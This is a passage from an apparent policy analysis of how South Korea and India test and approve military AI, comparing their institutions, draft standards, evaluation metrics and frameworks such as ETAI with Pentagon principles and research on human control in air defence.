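Development is expanding fastest. In July 2026 the ministry published preliminary specifications for a roughly 21.4 billion won platform to train and run AI on classified data (강, 2026, *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수*). In October it opened the first of five regional research hubs. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) lists hubs for command and control, AI agents, maritime logistics, automated target recognition for the air force, and robots for dangerous tasks such as mine clearance, but none for testing.

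### What the draft standards would measure

The quality agency launched a working group on standards for AI weapons on 14 July 2025. Its roughly 30 members come from the ministry, DAPA, the armed services, research institutes, AI organisations and arms companies, according to Financial News' *'AI Standardization Working Group' Launched* (2025). The first two standards cover data quality and model performance for object detection and tracking, the tasks the drone performs. The group plans to cover decision support, autonomous systems and models that combine several kinds of data next.

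No text of either standard is publicly known. The best guide to their likely content is a proposal by four of the quality agency's researchers, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Research on Ensuring Quality Assurance for the Introduction of AI-Enabled Weapon Systems*. The researchers propose checking data for readiness, consistency, diversity, sufficiency and accuracy, among other things. For the drone, this might involve checking whether the images include snow and dusk (diversity) and whether there are enough images of each type of vehicle (sufficiency).

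Kang and colleagues divide performance testing into two parts. Function tests score the model against its requirements on a prepared set of data. System tests check whether the model still works in bad weather, in situations its training did not cover, and under deliberate attack. For system tests they favour metamorphic testing, in which testers alter an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. If they add fog to a picture of a tank, for example, the model should still mark a tank. Testers can make many test cases this way from a few originals.

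The choice of score can decide whether a model passes. Kang and colleagues describe an unnamed Korean project that judged a classification model by its F1 score, when they thought another measure more suitable. For the drone, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of tanks the model finds, *FP* the number of civilian vehicles it wrongly marks as tanks, and *FN* the number of tanks it misses.

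Suppose a test contains 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. Model A finds 80 tanks and mistakes 4 civilian vehicles for tanks. Model B finds 95 tanks and mistakes 24. Both have an F1 score of about 0.87, so a contract that specified only this score would not distinguish between them, although B endangers six times as many civilian vehicles. If B were used over a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, at the same error rates it would find 9.5 tanks on average and still mistake 24 civilian vehicles for tanks. Its F1 score would fall to 0.44 only because there were fewer tanks.

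Kang and colleagues preferred the ROC curve, which plots the share of tanks a model finds against the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly marks as tanks, at different thresholds. Neither share depends on the mix of traffic, but the curve can make a model look better than it is when tanks are rare. Model B wrongly marks only 2.4% of civilian vehicles, yet on the second road about seven in ten of the vehicles it marks are civilian. A useful standard would therefore have to specify the threshold and the expected mix of vehicles as well as the score.

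The proposal places checks at three points in a weapon's life. Before developmental trials, the quality agency would assess the requirements, data and model, and recommend fixes to the developer. DAPA's project team could use the assessment to decide whether the system was ready for trials. At the start of production, the agency would repeat the developer's tests if the model or its inputs had changed, for example if the camera resolution was different. Otherwise it would only confirm that the software version was the same. In service, the armed forces or a contractor would collect new data, retrain the model and redeploy it, with technical help from the agency.

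This is more specific about changes to sensors than the Pentagon's 2023 directive, but it gives the tester less power. The agency would recommend and DAPA would decide. A developer could also use a different method for the production check if it guaranteed that the test was equivalent.

Kang and colleagues say the checks are needed because secrecy and a shortage of data mean that some systems may enter trials after limited training, and those trials cover only some scenarios. They also report that some AI systems the forces introduced on a trial basis performed worse in real conditions than expected. In a companion paper, *A Study on Data Quality Inspection and Monitoring*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) tried out data checks and monitoring on a system already in use, so the proposal has had at least some practical testing.

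The quality agency was still building its capacity in November 2026. ThinkforBL, a Korean AI testing company, was then studying how the agency could set up infrastructure to assess safety and robustness, under its third research contract with the agency in three years. 김 (2026), in *"AI 무기, 시험 잘 봤다고 믿을 수 있나"…씽크포비엘, 검증 중요성 강조*, reported a warning from the company's chief executive that old test methods could create an illusion of safety. The company has an interest in this warning because it sells AI tests, but the contract suggests that the agency could not yet apply demanding standards routinely. No adopted version of either standard was publicly known by early December.

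### A defence AI law still to come

South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026 and excludes national defence and security uses. Bae and Kim explain that legislators assumed other agencies would deal with those uses, but there was no clear legal basis for them elsewhere.

Thirty-three lawmakers from the ruling party and the largest opposition party submitted an Act on National Defense Artificial Intelligence on 27 January. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) summarises its aims as a national strategy for defence AI and a legal framework for its safe and responsible use. The sponsors argued that no existing law systematically regulated how the military develops and operates AI and manages its safety.

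The bill had support from both sides, but progress has been slow. In April the parliamentary defence committee passed 19 bills, but the AI bill is not among those named in the Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026). One of the 19 would require DAPA's head to set quality-assurance standards for each phase of a project, taking account of its technical complexity. That could give the agency's AI checks a legal basis, though it applies to military supplies in general. *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026) reports that in September the ministry was still pursuing a defence AI law alongside "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control.

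On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should normally amend existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI, except in defence and national security, where the government will first consider a separate law. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, also reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, so a bill is weak evidence that a law will follow. If a separate defence law passes, South Korea will have a statute on military AI, while the Pentagon has only a directive.

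### Seoul's wording beside Washington's

South Korea's UN submission can be compared directly with the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The submission covers only military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, so it cannot show whether Seoul follows the American rules on approving those weapons.

| Pentagon principle, 2020 | Closest wording in Seoul's 2025 submission | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
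| Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and people remain responsible for AI | "Humans remain responsible and accountable", and their responsibility can "never be transferred to machines" | Seoul adds accountability and rules out passing it to a machine. |
| Equitable: deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Safeguards against malfunctions, "including from data, algorithmic, and other biases" | Seoul treats bias as a cause of malfunction, not as a separate principle. |
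| Traceable: relevant staff understand the technology and can audit methods, data and documentation | Relevant personnel can "adequately understand, explain, trace, and trust the outputs" | Seoul does not mention audits. |
| Reliable: explicit, well-defined uses, with testing inside those uses for as long as the system is in service | "Reliability and trustworthiness" through "appropriate safeguards" | Seoul does not tie reliability to a defined use. |
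| Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | "Appropriate human involvement", including "human judgment and control over the use of force" | Seoul does not mention an off switch, but adds human control to human judgment. |

The American and Korean texts cover similar subjects, but their wording is much less alike. The wording is closest in the traceability row, but even there an American official must be able to audit how a team built the system, while a Korean official must understand and trust what it produces. The omission under reliability matters more to testers than this difference.

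Elsewhere, the submission mentions "rigorous testing and evaluation (T&E) protocols" and "verification, validation, and accreditation (VV&A)", both terms that a Pentagon official would recognise. VV&A is the Pentagon's long-standing term for approving simulations. But Seoul supports only "discussions and dialogues" on developing such measures, which falls short of committing to use them.

Some of the Korean wording did not originate in Washington. A UN group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019, before the Pentagon adopted its principles, that accountability cannot pass to machines. Most of the Korean list follows the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 REAIM summit, which South Korea co-hosted and whose text the United States also endorsed. Seoul also insists on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Washington dropped from its own Political Declaration in November 2023.

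South Korea and the United States held similar views on the form of future rules. Seoul called it premature to establish legally binding instruments before states share an understanding of responsible military AI, and warned that too much attention to risk could stifle innovation. It described the Political Declaration, REAIM and the UN talks as complementary. These positions are consistent with American influence, but South Korea's large defence industry and hostile neighbour give it its own reasons to avoid a treaty.

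### Joint exercises and Korean models

If standards spread through alliance practice, they should spread in joint exercises. In February 2025 the defence ministry said it planned to try GeDAI, a generative AI system it had built on public data rather than classified documents, in the next month's Freedom Shield exercise with American forces. An official said the aim was to learn how the allies might adopt it in their joint command-and-control system, and that users' comments would guide further development (Jung, 2025, *Defence Ministry to test out generative AI in South Korea-US military drill*).

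Jung wrote before the exercise, so the report is evidence that a trial was planned, not that it succeeded. The plan also fits poorly with the view that middle powers borrow from Washington, since South Korea was proposing to bring its own software into a shared system. Seoul could not have taken a rule for testing that software from the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which leaves out most decision-support software. The two forces may have privately agreed on a test method, but a trial that collects users' opinions does not require one.

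The ministry's longer-term plans show American influence more plainly. They include a Joint All-Domain Command and Control system, which has the same name as the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and weapons across the services. A common design would create pressure to use common data formats.

South Korea's military may use Korean models. Two domestic firms, Naver Cloud and NC AI, are competing to supply the armed forces with their own models, and Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, attributes the appeal of these models to the military's concern for security and control of its data. Korean testers have better access to training data and design records with a domestic model than they would with a rented American one. They still have to choose which tests to run, so the ministry could buy Korean models and judge them by American methods.

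### How much of this is borrowing?

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Kang and colleagues, researchers at the quality agency, who reviewed the Pentagon's 2020 principles and 2022 responsible-AI pathway, along with frameworks from Congress's audit office and the civilian standards institute NIST. They found two requirements common to all of them, suitable performance evaluation and continued management through a system's life, and built their own proposal around both. The American texts came first and the Korean researchers cite them, which meets the usual test for whether an idea has spread.

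However, the paper supports a different mechanism from the one Bae and Kim describe. The researchers took the ideas from public documents, and they do not mention an exercise exposing a mismatch or American forces asking for compatible test records. Researchers in a country with no American alliance could have read the same documents and made the same proposal.

They drew on international guidance as well as American documents, taking metamorphic testing from the standards bodies ISO and IEC. South Koreans help write such guidance. ETRI, a state-funded research institute, says its team led the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a general standard for testing AI systems. ThinkforBL is combining its data checks with robustness tests from the French company Numalis. In June 2026 DAPA and the quality agency invited bids for three projects to align civilian and military specifications, one of them on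 AI (방위사업청's *민·군규격표준화사업 연구개발과제 주관연구개발기관 공모* (2026)). So if a future Korean standard is worded like an American one, both may have drawn on the same civilian text.

The quality agency openly uses foreign models. It told Financial News that it would analyse the standards of advanced countries and redesign them into a distinctive "Korean Defense AI Standard System" that other countries would recognise. Its motive is partly commercial, as it also hopes to make Korean arms more competitive. South Korea already has a domestic body to apply the new standards, but it still lacks published thresholds that would show what the redesign keeps or drops.

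Similar calls for speed can also give a false impression of borrowing. The Korean action plan appeared in February 2026, a month after Hegseth's strategy, and both call for much faster adoption. But the committee behind the Korean plan had a draft by November 2025, when the Ministry of National Defense was reviewing its defence tasks. The ministry's earlier reform programme, *Defense Innovation 4.0*, had already called for much shorter weapons procurement. South Korea also has its own reason to hurry, since its pool of conscripts is shrinking.

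On this evidence, South Korea copied an organisation, shares much of the American vocabulary, and is adapting ideas about testing from several countries. The evidence of borrowing is weakest on weapons approval, because no Korean equivalent of the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is publicly known. That review has more power to stop a bad weapon than any other part of the American system, and allied forces can operate together without it.

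### The five questions for South Korea

South Korea's main weakness under these questions is that its tester, the quality agency, is not strictly independent. MLex's *South Korea working on standards for AI-applied weapons development* (2025) identifies the agency as DAPA's technology and quality-management arm. It is separate from the Agency for Defense Development and the firms that build the weapons, but it belongs to DAPA, which buys them. Arms companies also sit on the working group drafting the standards. Their engineers know which tests are practical, but the companies will have to pass those tests.

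| Question | South Korea, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is there a duty to test before fielding? | Ordinary weapons procurement includes trials, and Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons. No standard or law specific to military AI is publicly known to be in force. |
| Who tests? | Developers and the forces carry out trials. The quality agency would add AI checks under its researchers' 2024 proposal. |
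| Who approves? | DAPA's project team would decide whether a system is ready for trials. No senior review specific to AI weapons is publicly known. |
| Can someone waive the rule? | There is no published AI rule to waive. The 2024 proposal would let developers substitute an equivalent test at the production stage. |
| What does the government publish? | Principles, plans, budgets and some research on test methods, including criticism of current practice. It does not routinely publish results for named AI weapons. |

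## The view that middle powers write their own rules: India

India has no treaty alliance with the United States, and its governments have long valued "strategic autonomy", the freedom to choose partners issue by issue. On this view, such a state should set its own standards for military AI, support international rules on how forces use the technology but not on the technology itself, and decline to endorse texts that other states have drafted.

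The Government of India's *UNSG Submission*, sent to the UN Secretary-General, is the clearest official statement of the case. It calls for regulation to be "on the applications and use, and not on the technology". A rule on use might forbid the vehicle-spotting drone from attacking in towns, while a rule on technology might restrict its recognition model, which a road authority could also use to count lorries. India also insists on access to technology for development. Other states restricted high-technology exports to India for decades after its 1974 nuclear test, which helps explain this insistence.

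India also wants any regulation to respect "national jurisdiction and competence" and to allow for differences in national capacity. In practice, each state would decide who tests a weapon and what counts as passing. But India accepts that the laws of war apply fully to military AI, and it calls human judgement and oversight essential. It disagrees with Washington more about who should write the detailed rules than about what those rules should achieve.

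MP-IDSA, a think tank funded by India's defence ministry, describes India in *India and the Global LAWS Debates* as championing flexible, voluntary commitments. India did not sign the 2026 REAIM declaration (Vision IAS, *Military AI and the urgency of guardrails*, 2026), but it takes part in forums where it helps with the drafting. It chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and 2018, while the group was developing its guiding principles (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2024). India also co-sponsored the UN's first informal exchanges on military AI, in June 2026. In September, an Indian expert told a security forum in China that international norms should apply from the research and planning stages, before systems reach the battlefield (Business Standard, *Global norms for military AI needed before battlefield deployment*,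 2026).

India also has a practical reason to write its own standards, because foreign tests may not cover Indian conditions. Shaw points out in *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* that a model trained to find tanks in the deserts of Rajasthan may fail in the snows of Sikkim. Lack of oxygen above about 14,000 feet impairs judgement, so a soldier in Ladakh is less able to question a wrong detection than one on a range near sea level. Indian operators may also have to switch between a Russian radar screen, an Israeli drone feed and an Indian AI display. These differences are a good reason for India to choose its own test conditions, but a weaker reason for it to write separate principles. The 22 testing practices of 2024, which Indian experts also agreed on, already call for realistic data.

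The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gave supporters of this view another argument. *Defence Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Ikigai Law, observes that a state that pays for its own models and runs them on its own computers is less likely to face a supplier who refuses its demands. In March 2026 Sarvam AI, which is building India's national language model, launched a version that can run without any outside network. In October the armed forces' joint headquarters signed an agreement with Sarvam on research, training and decision support (Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026)).

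A domestic model would give Indian testers more to inspect. It would also make the state the main funder, co-developer and main user of the same software, with no outside supplier in a position to object. India is still far from self-sufficient. It imports its AI processors, and Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, notes that it runs open-source language models on Western cloud systems. Shaw adds that the algorithms in much of India's advanced equipment, including the Russian S-400 air defence system, are often proprietary. India cannot make foreign suppliers give it access to such code, even if its own standards demand it.

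### Who runs military AI in India

A government task force recommended the present structure in 2018. Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, dates the two main bodies, the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, to February 2019. The defence minister chairs the council, whose members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary and the head of the state research organisation DRDO. The council sets strategy, and the project agency carries it out with the services, state-owned arms companies and private firms.

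The agency manages 1 billion rupees a year for AI projects, a little over $10 million, and has identified more than 75 of them. Shaw cites 40 projects delivered out of 70. He objects that the agency counts a project as complete once the code works, when operators may still be prone to trust it too much. Neither body's published role includes certifying or stopping a system.

Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force, writes joint policy and technology plans, but the services still develop much of their AI separately. Joshi and Shaw warn that models trained on one service's data will not reflect what the other services know. For instance, an army air-defence model might fail to recognise a navy helicopter.

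DRDO has the widest role. Its laboratories develop AI for surveillance, robotics and command systems, and one of them, the Scientific Analysis Group, wrote the framework for judging whether military AI is trustworthy. DRDO also includes the Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification (CEMILAC), which clears the design of military aircraft and airborne systems for flight. A separate directorate, DGAQA, checks the quality of aeronautical production. CEMILAC's engineers may be rigorous and independent-minded, but DRDO also employs the people who build many of the systems they clear.

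A few bodies outside DRDO could also shape the rules. The defence ministry's Directorate of Standardisation sets common requirements for the services and adopts civilian standards where they fit. India's civilian standards bureau takes part in the international ISO/IEC committee on AI, so some Indian standards will come from texts that India negotiated with dozens of other countries. The defence procurement manual, revised in April 2024, has a chapter on projects whose main product is the output of an AI system.

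### The ETAI framework

General Anil Chauhan, then chief of defence staff, and DRDO's chairman, Samir Kamat, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework and Guidelines on 17 October 2024. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, ETAI has three layers. The first consists of five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The second is a set of criteria for evaluating systems, and the third is a set of guidelines that give developers and evaluators specific measures for meeting those criteria.

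For the drone, the principle might be robustness, the criterion might be that fog should not sharply reduce the number of tanks the model finds, and the measure might be a test on images with fog. This example is invented, because the government's announcements do not list the actual criteria or measures. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* quotes the defence ministry's launch statement, which describes the layers in general terms. DRDO officials call the framework "risk-based", which usually means stricter checks for more dangerous uses, but they have not publicly explained how it sorts uses by risk. The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders can compare ETAI's headings with the Pentagon's 2020 principles but cannot compare the two countries' tests.

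| ETAI principle, 2024 | Closest Pentagon principle, 2020 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | Reliable | ETAI names robustness. The Pentagon ties reliability to explicit, well-defined uses and to testing for as long as the system is in service. |
| Safety and security | Reliable | The Pentagon treats safety and security as things that reliability testing must cover. |
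| Transparency | Traceable | The Pentagon specifies that staff can audit methods, data and documentation. |
| Fairness | Equitable | The Pentagon calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. ETAI's public summary gives only the heading. |
| Privacy | None | The Pentagon's five principles do not mention privacy. |
| None | Responsible | ETAI has no principle on the judgment of staff or on human responsibility. |
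| None | Governable | ETAI has no principle on detecting unintended behaviour and switching a system off, though its safety criteria may cover this. |

The two gaps in ETAI, "responsible" and "governable", concern people, namely who answers for a system and who can stop it, while ETAI's five principles describe properties of software. India's UN submission does call for human judgement and oversight, but in a separate paragraph from the one on ETAI. An evaluator using ETAI as a checklist could therefore pass a drone on all five principles even if nobody had decided which officer may overrule it.

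ETAI's headings are closer to civilian lists of what makes AI trustworthy than to the Pentagon's. For example, the American standards institute NIST includes reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness in its 2023 AI risk framework. At the launch, DRDO's Suma Varughese said that ETAI's principles, criteria and measures applied equally to other sectors, which is more natural for rules about software quality than for rules about when to attack.

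India has described ETAI's status inconsistently. In the UN submission, which appears to date from after the launch, the government wrote that it "is developing" the framework. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament, Kamaljeet Sehrawat, told the UN disarmament committee that India "has developed" it, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). The difference may be due to loose drafting, or DRDO may have launched the document in 2024 before evaluators had the procedures to apply it.

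### Checking modules, and then aircraft

Virk and Virk infer two weaknesses in DRDO's unpublished 2025 guidelines for checking military AI software, besides the reliance on internal reviewers. The guidelines seem to cover individual modules rather than the complete system, and to require initial checks rather than continuous ones.

A little arithmetic shows why checking modules separately can mislead. Suppose the drone depends on a camera that keeps a vehicle in view, a model that recognises it, and a display that the operator reads correctly. Each works 95 times in 100 in its own test. If the failures are independent, all three work together with probability

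0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86.

The drone would miss the requirement of 95 vehicles in 100 even though every module had passed. Each module would need to succeed about 98.3% of the time to meet it. These figures assume that the modules fail independently, which is seldom true. If dust makes the camera and the model fail on the same occasions, the combined figure may be better than 86%. It may also be much worse, because the model scored 95% on sharp images and now receives shaky ones.

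Initial checks have a different weakness in that they miss any later drift in the model's performance. Virk and Virk still call the guidelines a good beginning, but they cannot show how the guidelines work in practice. DRDO could answer much of the criticism by publishing an unclassified version.

CEMILAC's work is easier to follow. India's military airworthiness rules assume that software changes only through formal modifications, but developers may retrain an AI model more often than that process can handle. At a workshop in Bengaluru in 2024, CEMILAC discussed a category for AI that is not critical to flight, such as software for maintenance or diagnosis. It has since begun pilot studies on certifying such software and plans an airworthiness directive to add the certification method to the existing rules. No adopted directive was publicly known by early December 2026.

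This is a cautious way to begin, since an error in a maintenance forecast is usually less dangerous than one in a flight control system. But software that is not critical to flight can still cause harm, because a program could suggest completely wrong targets while the aircraft flies perfectly. CEMILAC can decide whether an aircraft is safe to fly, but its planned method would not determine whether the targets suggested by its software are safe to act on.

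CEMILAC's evaluation templates also show that national rules can draw heavily on foreign ones. Two of their three sources, DO-178C and DO-330, are standards for airborne software and software tools from RTCA, an American body. The third, AMLAS, is a University of York method for building a documented argument that a machine-learning component is safe. India still has real control, because its officials decide how to adapt these texts and who applies them.

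### A proposed certification authority

Virk and Virk want the defence ministry to create a Defence AI Aviation Certification Authority. The authority would grade AI functions from A to E by the consequences of failure, as civil aviation does, but would count harm to the mission as well as to flight safety. Weapon safety interlocks would get grade A, the strictest, and office analytics grade E. Software that points out possible targets would get grade C, or in some cases B. Testers would have to use data from the region where forces will operate, and the display would have to help the operator understand each suggestion.

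The grades do not separately measure harm to civilians. Mistaking a bus for a troop carrier may do little damage to the mission and none to the aircraft, but it could kill everyone on the bus. A legal weapon review might identify this risk, but Article 36 does not bind India.

Systems would also pass through four gates as they gained autonomy. They would first advise a person, then act under an operator's veto, then plan and act within fixed limits, and finally adapt within the conditions the authority had certified them for. The drone that only marks vehicles would be at the first gate. To move on, it would have to meet limits on accuracy and false alarms and work well for its users. A change in operating conditions would trigger recertification at the final gate, and a board would control model updates at every gate.

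The proposed authority would not be a strictly independent tester, because its members would include the air force, which buys the aircraft, and DRDO and the state manufacturer HAL, which develop them. Virk and Virk partly make up for this by proposing that the ministry report to Parliament and that the national auditor review its work. They proposed that the authority start in 2025 or 2026, but no decision to create it was publicly known by early December 2026.

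### Autonomous weapons with "meaningful human oversight"

Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff has also drawn up an AI policy for all three services. According to *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, 2026) in The Economic Times, the policy formally embraces lethal autonomous weapon systems, drone swarms, AI-powered cyber operations and predictive battlefield analysis. It also calls for "meaningful human oversight". No official text is publicly known, so Pubby's report is the main evidence of what the policy contains.

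"Oversight" can cover very different arrangements. Gowri describes a progression in which people first take part throughout a system's work, then supervise it and step in when necessary, and finally let it run with minimal intervention. A supervisor with ten minutes and a clear picture of the situation has meaningful oversight. Shaw imagines an S-400 operator who has only nine seconds to decide whether a radar track is a cruise missile or a civilian drone. The operator can refuse permission to fire but doesn't have time to work out whether there is a reason to. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is equally broad, but its 2023 directive also requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons. It is not publicly known whether the Indian policy has a similar procedure.

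The policy is consistent with India's diplomacy, since India opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and wants to regulate uses instead of technology. A parliamentary committee confirmed that DRDO and state-owned companies were researching lethal autonomous weapons, according to Ikigai Law. Progress may be slower than the policy implies. A defence ministry pilot study of such weapons found a "gap between our aspirations and the current capabilities of our defence base", according to WebJosh's *MoD study on AI-powered weapons highlights gap between India’s aspirations and capabilities*.

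The policy is harder to reconcile with the strictest Indian proposal for testing, by Virk and Virk, which would not let AI authorise lethal effects at any gate. If the services want weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, even the proposed authority could not approve them, and India would need another procedure or an exception.

### The critics and the official reply

Gowri, who works at an Indian air-power think tank, argues that India has institutions and principles but no "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms". Compliance depends on each organisation's internal practice, and no law sets a penalty for ignoring the rules. Shaw calls ETAI "a development framework, not an operational one", because it guides the engineers who build a system but gives officers in the field no procedure for questioning it. The 2017 joint doctrine does not specify how to verify a target that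 AI suggests, or when a soldier may override the system.

Shaw also thinks the present rules wrongly encourage officers to accept a system's warnings, because an officer who rejects a correct warning may be blamed for ignoring intelligence, while one who accepts a false warning can cite it in their defence. He recommends legal protection for commanders who reasonably overrule a system, and wants operators to look for one piece of evidence against its advice before they attack. His scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how Indian forces could fail but not how often they do. His one Indian precedent is the 2019 shooting-down of an Indian helicopter by the country's own air defences, which by his account was not strictly an AI failure.

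Both critics, Gowri and Shaw, want India to adopt more military AI, which makes it harder to dismiss their complaints as hostility to the technology.

No official has publicly answered them by name. The closest thing to a reply came from Lieutenant General Vipul Singhal at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Rediff's *AI in Defence* reports that Singhal wanted India to institutionalise human control, "not as a slogan, but as law", and to define where AI may assist, where it may recommend and where humans must decide. Singhal also argued that forces should test AI-enabled systems as they test weapons, with the same certification and deliberate attacks, because a model trained on clean satellite images will fail amid smoke, mud and deception.

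Singhal's statement goes further as policy than ETAI's five principles, but it largely concedes Gowri's point because it describes what India must do without citing a law that already does it. India's later statements at the UN have also been general. In November 2026, India again called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

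The government could defend ETAI better than its officials have by arguing that rules can bind without being law. The Pentagon's directive is not a statute, but it binds the department's staff. Ordinary Indian procurement already includes technical evaluation, user trials and quality assurance, steps that CENJOWS (2026), the joint-warfare think tank that published Shaw's brief, explained to arms companies at a workshop. A ministry could use those steps to enforce ETAI without a new law, by refusing to buy a system that lacks the required evidence. But public accounts of ETAI mention no such condition and identify no official who can reject a system for failing to meet it, a gap that matters more for safety than the lack of penalties.

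### Divergence, localisation or decoupling?

India's approach is best described as incomplete localisation. Indian bodies are adapting foreign methods to Indian aircraft and conditions, but the foreign norms they are localising seem to come mainly from civilian AI guidance and aviation standards. ETAI came four years after the Pentagon's principles and shares several of their aims and similar headings, but this is weak evidence of American influence because civilian lists are a closer match.

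India diverges most clearly in diplomacy, where it rejects the idea that a group of states can draft rules and then invite others to sign. It still works with the United States. The two governments signed a ten-year defence framework in October 2025, and in March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said in New Delhi that Washington wanted "vigorous, self-assured states, not dependencies". Defence cooperation alone is unlikely to spread US testing rules if Washington does not ask its partners to adopt them.

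Decoupling remains possible, and of the explanations it should most worry anyone who relies on ETAI. Two years after the launch, there is no publicly known case of DRDO or the services delaying or rejecting a system because of the framework. The forces were also using AI before the framework existed. Joshi reports that the army used predictive tools against Chinese troops on the disputed border in December 2022 and acquired an offensive drone swarm in February 2023. But those systems may have gone through thorough ordinary trials, and secrecy could hide later rejections. CEMILAC's pilot studies also suggest that at least one Indian body is trying to turn principles into procedures. An adopted airworthiness directive, or a tender that makes ETAI evidence a condition of purchase, would be strong evidence against decoupling.

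How India compares with the United States also depends on which American policy one uses. India has no public approval procedure for autonomous weapons like the one in the January 2023 directive. Singhal's February 2026 call for weapons-grade certification sounds more cautious than Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, but it was made in a speech, whereas the strategy gave orders to Hegseth's department.

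### The five questions for India

| Question | India, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Is there a duty to test before fielding? | Ordinary procurement includes evaluation and user trials. No binding duty specific to military AI is publicly known. |
| Who tests? | Developers, DRDO and the services. CEMILAC and DGAQA check airborne systems. No strictly independent tester of military AI is publicly known. |
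| Who approves? | CEMILAC clears aircraft and airborne systems for flight. No senior review of autonomous weapons is publicly known. |
| Can someone waive the rule? | There is no published AI rule to waive. India has an emergency procurement route, but its effect on AI testing is not public. |
| What does the government publish? | ETAI's five principles and statements to the UN. The full ETAI criteria, DRDO's 2025 guidelines, the tri-service policy and test results do not appear to be public. |

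## The view that combat use and arms sales lower the standard

South Korea and India already use military AI but are still writing standards for it. Some scholars and campaigners think this use matters more than the written standards. If armed forces keep fielding lightly tested weapons, and other states buy them without asking for better evidence, light testing may become the standard whatever official documents require.

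### How practice can make a norm

Bode and Huelss (2018) set out the theory behind this view in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*. They criticise earlier research for looking for norms almost entirely in public debate. They distinguish fundamental norms, which concern what is right (such as respect for human rights), from procedural norms, which concern what works inside an organisation (such as reacting quickly). Scholars usually assume that procedures put fundamental norms into effect, but Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can also shape those norms, because choices about design, testing, training and use help decide what a phrase like "human control" means.

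Suppose a rule requires an operator to control every attack by the vehicle-spotting drone but does not specify how much time the operator needs. Designers build a screen that gives the operator eight seconds, and instructors train crews to meet that limit. After crews have worked this way for ten years, the army treats eight seconds as enough time for "control", although nobody proposed it as a standard.

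Bode and Huelss accept that some procedural norms work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous programmes after investing heavily in them. Their article proposes a line of research but does not test the theory. Its main precedent is the US drone campaign against terrorism, which used remotely controlled aircraft.

### What the air defence study found

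In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) looked for such a norm in air defence, where some weapons have had automatic modes for decades. They compiled a catalogue of 28 systems from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministry documents, think-tank reports and press coverage. At least 60 states have operated these systems. Eleven are short-range systems that protect a ship or base, eleven defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The catalogue includes British, Israeli, South Korean and Indian systems but no Turkish ones. It records each system's automated functions and upgrades and, where possible, its response time and how many targets it can handle at once.

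In manual mode, a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system can detect a target and fire within set limits while a person supervises and can abort. Many of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing. People who helped design India's missile defence system have said it is so automated that it may need a person only to abort an interception.

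Bode and Watts also examined failures involving the American Aegis and Patriot systems and the Russian Buk and Tor. They conclude that operators have gone from controlling these weapons to supervising them, often without the time, information or training to question the system's recommendations.

The Patriot provides the best evidence for this view. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria based on such missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Exercises had already shown that it was poor at recognising friendly aircraft, and a Pentagon advisory board was puzzled that nobody had made a robust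 fix.

Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system like the Patriot uses lethal force. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, wrote that in practice this could mean little more than a "warm body" at the control station. If he is right, the requirement weakened in practice without any change to the legal text, as the theory predicts.

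The study has several limits, and Bode and Watts acknowledge the first. The catalogue records what systems can do, but the rules for when crews should use each mode are mostly secret. The case studies all involve disasters, so they cannot show how often operators prevent one. No middle power made any of the four systems. The study traces how the operator's role changed, not how much testing was done, so it supports a claim about falling test standards only by analogy.

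### From one light check to a normal one

Applied to testing, the argument has four steps:

1. A state at war sends the drone into combat after 30 trials without a failure, although its own standard calls for 300. Thirty clean trials support only a failure rate below about 10%.
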